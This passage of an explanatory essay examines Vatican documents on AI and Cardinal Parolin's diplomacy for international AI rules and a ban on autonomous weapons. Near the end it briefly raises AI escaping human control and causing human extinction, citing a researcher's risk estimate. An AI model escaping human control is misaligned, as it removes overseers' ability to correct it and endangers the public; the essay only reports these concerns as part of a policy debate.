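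*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) goes further and places human and artificial intelligence in "the same ontological category", meaning they are the same basic kind of thing despite many differences. It compares the belief that human intelligence has a special status to the old belief that the Earth stood at the centre of the universe, and AI to a newly found planet. The comparison is attractive but assumes a good deal, because machine understanding, unlike the movement of planets, has no agreed measure.

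Banchoff makes a similar point in the dicasteries' defence in Commonweal. He argues that the beliefs that the mind arises solely from the physical workings of the brain and that computers might become conscious are themselves articles of faith. He finds the Christian view compatible with the best scientific evidence, which is a modest claim, since other views are compatible with it too. He also accepts that the gap between people and machines may close if someone explains consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduces them in a machine, a concession absent from footnote 10.

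Other defenders draw the distinction more firmly. *AI and the Vatican* holds that human and artificial intelligence differ in substance, not degree. A high-speed train moves much faster than a person walks, but someone still has to decide which cities it should connect. The National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* (2026) argues that advances in AI only make human dignity clearer. But it also relies on a psychiatrist's observation that current systems cannot continually learn from new information, and better engineering could overturn that argument too.

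Filipović has a different objection. He argues that the dicasteries separate human openness to truth from technology, even though people can only approach the truth with technologies and other tools. A biologist needs a microscope to study cells, and AI could be another such instrument. He doesn't think this damages the note much, because the note is not hostile to technology. Paragraph 2 describes technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God.

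The emphasis on relationships in *Antiqua et Nova* may be more widely accepted than its account of the soul. Travagnin (2026), in *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"*, finds that the treatment of intelligence and relationality as defining human features also resonates with Buddhist and Confucian thought. This helps a text that seeks readers outside the Church, but the agreement is limited, since most Buddhist schools deny that anyone has a permanent soul.

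### What the dicasteries cite

Antiqua et Nova draws most of its material on AI from Francis, especially his peace message of January 2024, his message on communications later that month and his speech to the G7. It also cites UNESCO, a UN advisory body and secular thinkers such as Hannah Arendt.

Antiqua et Nova does not name the Rome Call or use the word "algorethics" in any of its 117 paragraphs. This is odd because it twice cites the address that Francis prepared for the Pontifical Academy for Life on 28 February 2020, the day the Rome Call was first signed. It also quotes a list of values from a speech he gave in 2023: "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". The list covers all of the Rome Call's principles except accountability, which Antiqua et Nova calls for separately in paragraph 46.

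The dicasteries have not explained why Antiqua et Nova does not mention the Rome Call. The text cites sources other than Church documents, so its doctrinal nature does not account for the omission. Given what they write about corporate power, the dicasteries may have preferred not to endorse a pledge whose signatories include large technology companies, but this is only a guess.

*Antiqua et Nova* cites the Holy See's mission to the United Nations twice. Footnote 169 cites an October 2022 statement on the duty of states to protect people from intrusive surveillance. Footnote 186 cites an April 2024 statement to the UN Disarmament Commission, in which the mission argued that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" able to comply with humanitarian law. The mission belongs to the diplomatic service that Parolin's office runs, so the document's treatment of privacy and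 weapons draws on the work of his diplomats.

### From the note to Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and industry, which began modern Catholic social teaching. The choice of date implies that AI is as significant as the Industrial Revolution.

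The encyclical keeps the dicasteries' concern with what is distinctively human. Sister Ilia Delio, a Franciscan theologian, sums up its answer to what it means to be human in one word, "remain". According to Global Sisters Report, she finds that answer too small for the Catholic tradition and for the present moment. Delio (2025) had already argued that the Vatican lacks a way of integrating science and religion that can properly assess technology's influence. Her criticism applies to both documents, since each starts from a human nature that people must protect.

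The biggest change is that the encyclical has more authority. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* credits the dicasteries with laying the ethical groundwork and describes the encyclical as carrying the full weight of Catholic social teaching. This matters most for weapons. In 2025 the dicasteries repeated a demand Francis had made in a speech, and now a pope has condemned lethal AI weapons in an encyclical.

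Leo also calls on people to "disarm" AI, a verb the dicasteries did not use. On its face, this demand is broader than the prohibition in paragraph 100 because it applies to AI itself, not just one class of weapon.

Leo also departs from the dicasteries on war. They had judged autonomous weapons by the rule that war must be a last resort, citing the passage of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, that lists the conditions for using military force in self-defence. Those conditions come from just war theory, which Leo calls "outdated", according to Global Sisters Report. That weakens the basis for one of the two objections to autonomous weapons. The other objection, that a machine that cannot make moral judgements should not choose whom to kill, does not depend on just war theory.

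## Parolin's position: common rules agreed among states

Cardinal Parolin wants governments to agree on common rules for AI. He argues that the technology crosses borders, and that its power is growing faster than both individual conscience and the institutions that should guide it. The Holy See specifically demands a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons, but Parolin has said much less about what the rules for AI in general should contain or who should enforce them.

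### Which words are his own

Parolin signs many messages on the pope's behalf, and they are easy to mistake for his own opinions. In July 2025, he signed one to the AI for Good summit, a Geneva meeting organised by the UN's telecommunications agency. It encouraged participants to establish "a coordinated local and global governance of AI". The title of Parolin (2025), *Message of the Holy Father*, shows that this request was Pope Leo's.

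Leo's message to the 2026 summit, *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, signed by Parolin (2026), offered the Holy See's "openness to dialogue" but did not ask for governance. The Holy See is unlikely to have retreated from its position, since the message introduced a video about *Magnifica Humanitas* and the Holy See called for robust governance at another UN meeting the same month. Its Geneva mission also organised a discussion of the encyclical at the summit, according to Vatican City State's *High-Level Conversation in Geneva on the Encyclical Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

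Speaking for the Holy See at the United Nations Summit of the Future in September 2024, Parolin told governments there was "an urgent need to regulate" technology. According to the text from the Holy See Mission (2024), he wanted a framework that would cover the whole life of an AI system and address data protection, accountability, bias and jobs.

His reasoning is easier to follow in his speeches to Catholic groups and remarks to reporters. He still speaks there as the pope's chief diplomat, so he is unlikely to stray far from the pope's views.

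### Why one country's law is not enough

Parolin gave his most detailed speech on AI in June 2024 to Centesimus Annus, a Vatican foundation that promotes Catholic social teaching. In *Cardinal Parolin Address to CAPP, June 2024*, he described the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets stricter duties for riskier ones. He noted that most companies developing generative AI are based outside Europe and concluded that they are not subject to the Act.

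That is not quite right, because the Act also covers foreign companies that offer their AI in the EU. But it does not generally govern what those companies do elsewhere, so a weaker form of his argument still holds. He called for an international agreement that would hold all companies in the sector to the same criteria, "at least in the form of a voluntary code of conduct".

Parolin was stricter about the environment, saying that tracking the water use of big technology companies should be mandatory. He cited an estimate that training GPT-3 had used 700,000 litres of fresh water. He also warned that it becomes harder to determine who is accountable as machines carry out more decisions.

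Parolin spoke to the foundation's American affiliate in September 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he warned that the concentration of AI development in a few powerful corporations poses serious risks to democracy and global equality. He also recalled that Pope Francis had called for multilateral agreements and for international organisations to enforce them. Enforceable agreements go well beyond a voluntary code, although Parolin presented the idea as Francis's and did not explain how enforcement would work.

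Parolin does not expect law to be enough. In the June speech he asked for major investment in education for people of all ages, because regulations work better when people understand the machines. Such education would help a patient question an automated diagnosis, but it would do little to restrain a government that wants to build autonomous weapons.

"I'm not a technologist," Parolin told reporters in the southern Italian town of Oria in August 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Parolin*. He said AI had astounded him when it answered him like a real person. He considered such inventions good in themselves but complained that people too often use them merely to make money. That complaint alone is a reason for regulation but not for international regulation, since each country can regulate its own companies. His case for common rules depends more on companies working across borders and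 countries competing with one another.

### The launch of Magnifica Humanitas

Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office (2026) programme listed Cardinals Fernández and Czerny, the theologians Anna Rowlands and Léocadie Lushombo, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Parolin was to give the conclusion before the pope spoke.

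Some people worried beforehand that Olah's presence would look like a papal endorsement of his company or of the AI industry, according to the National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). Leo thanked him and said he wanted to "walk together" with him despite their differences. Olah said in his speech that researchers studying AI models find evidence of introspection, along with internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease", whereas the encyclical holds that AI systems do not understand what they produce.

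Parolin said that during the Industrial Revolution the Church could not always talk directly to the people driving social change, but that it is already in dialogue with governments, universities and businesses today. He thought that listening to them made the Church's own contribution more effective, as Arocho Esteves reported in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a call for moral wisdom in the age of AI*.

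Parolin also warned that AI's power is growing so fast that it may exceed the ability of individual consciences, "and even of institutions, to guide it". In the Italian text, *Discorso di apertura* (2026), he called AI an epochal turning point that concentrates the question of humanity's future.

If he is right about conscience, a pledge by well-meaning executives will not be enough. But his point about institutions complicates his own approach, because the United Nations is one of the institutions struggling to keep up. One of his diplomats, Monsignor Marco Formica, told the UN in June 2026 that norms were falling further behind technology, according to Catholic Culture. He was speaking at the first dialogue with the heads of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The Holy See Mission (2026) welcomed the panel's work. The panel can tell governments what the risks are, but governments still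 have to agree on what to do.

### Countries that "want to go it alone"

By September 2026 some AI researchers were asking for slower development too. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*.

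Parolin responded on 16 September at a conference on faith and reason at the Italian parliament. He hoped that ethical reasoning was behind the industry's calls for regulation. He was more worried that some countries, which he did not name, "want to go it alone". He called for common rules, made with everyone's involvement, that could "genuinely govern this phenomenon".

He also thanked Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, for asking states to cooperate on AI, according to Adibuah's *Cardeal Parolin alerta sobre ameaças da inteligência artificial* (2026). He was probably referring to a letter Mattarella had sent to Leo two days earlier, for Leo's 71st birthday. In it, Mattarella warned that new technologies could threaten the central place of human beings, according to Sky TG24's *AI, Mattarella* (2026).

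Parolin continued the argument the following week at a UN meeting in New York on AI and human development, where he asked governments to "embrace the concept of limits". He warned that those with the most technical and economic resources might impose their own view of reality on everyone else, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*. *Vatican’s top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, ‘limits’ on AI* (Orendain, 2026), a report for OSV News, describes his appeal as a call for limits on the fast pace of AI development. The passage about limits in Catholic Culture's report is less specific. It sets no maximum speed or size for new models, and a government could accept it without changing any policy.

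On 26 September, Parolin told the UN General Assembly that he was concerned about the breakdown of multilateralism, the practice of countries solving problems together, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin, at UN, underscores dignity of human person, importance of peace*. He returned to AI in October at the 150th anniversary of a canon law faculty, where he argued that law should guide AI's development and help reduce inequality, according to Zazoom's *Parolin* (2026), a summary of a Vatican News report.

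### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Holy See has its longest record on lethal autonomous weapons. Parolin said in his September 2024 speech that it had worked on the issue since 2014 and wanted international regulations to stop the weapons' uncontrolled development. His moral objection was that machines cannot judge right and wrong, and *Antiqua et Nova* repeated it a few months later.

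In 2021, he added, the Holy See used a review conference on conventional weapons to propose an international body to oversee the ethics of military AI. The treaty under review restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. Governments do not appear to have taken up the proposal.

The Holy See has since focused on a ban. In September 2023 it asked the General Assembly for a binding agreement and a moratorium on these weapons, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, one of its envoys, later backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a legally binding ban by 2026. OSV News reported that he argued that weapons outside real human control cross every legal and humanitarian line and, "above all", every ethical one.

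In September 2025 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who runs the foreign-relations section of Parolin's office, told the Security Council that replacing human judgement on matters of life and death would cross "inviolable boundaries", according to the Holy See Mission (2025). In February 2026 another diplomat, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, repeated the call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference includes all the nuclear powers but has struggled for years to agree on its priorities, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

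The main talks on these weapons take place elsewhere in Geneva, among the members of the conventional weapons treaty. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

That task gives the Holy See a starting point, but it falls well short of the binding ban by 2026 that Caccia supported. The slow pace strengthens the argument for a moratorium, because armies can keep developing these weapons while the experts talk. The Holy See's influence on the talks is hard to judge, since many governments and campaign groups have also pressed for rules.

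### How Parolin uses the pledge and the doctrinal note

In September 2024 Parolin named the Rome Call as an example of the "concrete steps" the Church had taken on AI ethics. Later in the same speech he discussed multilateral agreements and asked for them to be enforced, so he evidently regards the Rome Call, a voluntary pledge, as a useful beginning but not enough on its own.

In June, Parolin had been more critical of the Rome Call's central idea, algorethics, which is the effort to build ethics into algorithms. He said it treats AI as a moral agent and offers an ethics of intention. He wanted to add an ethics of consequences, which judges an action by its results.

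Parolin's description is unfair to the Rome Call, which makes people responsible for what machines do, but he identified a real weakness in relying on good intentions. Suppose a bank signs the pledge, designs a lending system with good intentions and still turns down far too many creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood. Someone applying an ethics of intention might excuse the bank, while a regulator concerned with consequences would examine the refusals and order it to fix the system. Parolin did not mention regulators at this point in the speech, but his argument supports giving them this role.

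Both 2024 speeches came before *Antiqua et Nova*. The message Parolin signed for Leo in July 2025 follows the note closely, including its view that users share responsibility for AI with developers. The note states that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", but the message makes this claim firmer by leaving out "currently". The firmer claim is simpler to present to diplomats, but it would be easier to disprove if AI became more capable.

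### Parolin and Antiqua et Nova on human extinction

In a November 2025 message to a Rome conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI, Parolin asked whether people would "sooner or later" cause their own extinction by creating "artificial forms of life". UGCC's *Cardinal Parolin* (2025), a Vatican News report reposted by the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, presented this as a warning that humanity risks extinction. That is a fair reading of his concern, but he put it as a question and did not estimate how likely extinction was.

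*Antiqua et Nova* takes existential risk seriously but treats misuse by malicious people as the more pressing danger. This is compatible with Parolin's position. The dicasteries ranked the dangers by how soon they might arrive, while Parolin asked about something that might happen "sooner or later" and did not rank it above misuse. In June 2024 he had also rejected both apocalyptic scenarios and the belief that technology will solve every problem. In any case, a cardinal's message to a conference cannot revise a doctrinal note.

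The dicasteries and Parolin seem to have different dangers in mind. The dicasteries see AI as a tool, while Parolin's "artificial forms of life" sounds more like something that could replace people. He then asked whether humans would "degenerate into mere simulations", so he may have meant a loss of humanity as much as literal death. He did not explain the phrase "artificial forms of life", which does not fit well with the note's position that AI is not alive in the way a person is.

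The difference could affect policy. Governments can concentrate on keeping AI away from criminals and aggressive armies if the main danger is misuse, but they would also need to restrain well-meaning developers if AI could escape human control. Parolin's language had moved toward the second concern by September 2026, when he said that "the future of humanity is really at stake here" and asked for limits. But he was still talking about countries that act alone, and he did not adopt Hubinger's estimate or endorse a particular account of how AI might kill everyone. He and the dicasteries differ mainly in emphasis, and governments could act on both concerns at once.

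### What can the Holy See do without enforcement?

One objection to Parolin's approach is that the Holy See cannot enforce the rules he wants. It has no vote at the United Nations, and it cannot impose serious economic sanctions or shut down a data centre. The states whose agreement matters most also have the strongest reasons to refuse. A government that restrains its companies or army may fall behind a rival that does not, and an appeal to conscience does not remove that risk. An agreement could reduce it if each side could check that the other was complying, but Parolin has not proposed a way to do this.

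His defenders can reply that the Holy See does not need to enforce the rules itself. States would enforce them through their own laws and international organisations, and the Holy See's task is to help them agree. It has some advantages in that role: it has diplomatic relations with most of the world's governments, it has no AI industry to protect, and it can bring together people who might not otherwise meet. In October 2026 representatives of the Holy See and international scientists discussed AI safety and control at the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican, according to Zazoom's *IA dal Vaticano l’appello a regole e responsabilità umane* (2026). The same month Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads an organisation concerned about AI's risks, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", Catholic Culture reported in *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

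Tegmark already wanted stronger action on AI, so his praise is weak evidence that the Vatican can persuade reluctant governments. Better evidence comes from 1984, when papal mediators helped Argentina and Chile settle a border conflict that had brought them close to war. But both countries had large Catholic populations and had asked the pope to help. The United States and Russia have not asked him to mediate over autonomous weapons.

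Parolin is realistic about how slowly this work goes. Speaking about Ukraine on 16 September, he described the Holy See's diplomacy as one "of sowing" that had not yet produced a harvest, Adibuah reported. Such patience suits a long peace process but is riskier with AI, which changes within months.

Parolin may also have to choose between rules that include everyone and rules that are strong, because a broader agreement gives reluctant states more power to weaken it. Nuclear weapons offer a precedent, and Leo drew the comparison himself at the encyclical's launch. He said the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament because great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control", according to the Holy See Press Office. In 2017 the Holy See was among the first to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined. If the Geneva experts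 produce a weak text on autonomous weapons, the Holy See could again support a stricter treaty among fewer states. That treaty would bind its members and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but it would probably leave out the countries that Parolin fears will act alone.
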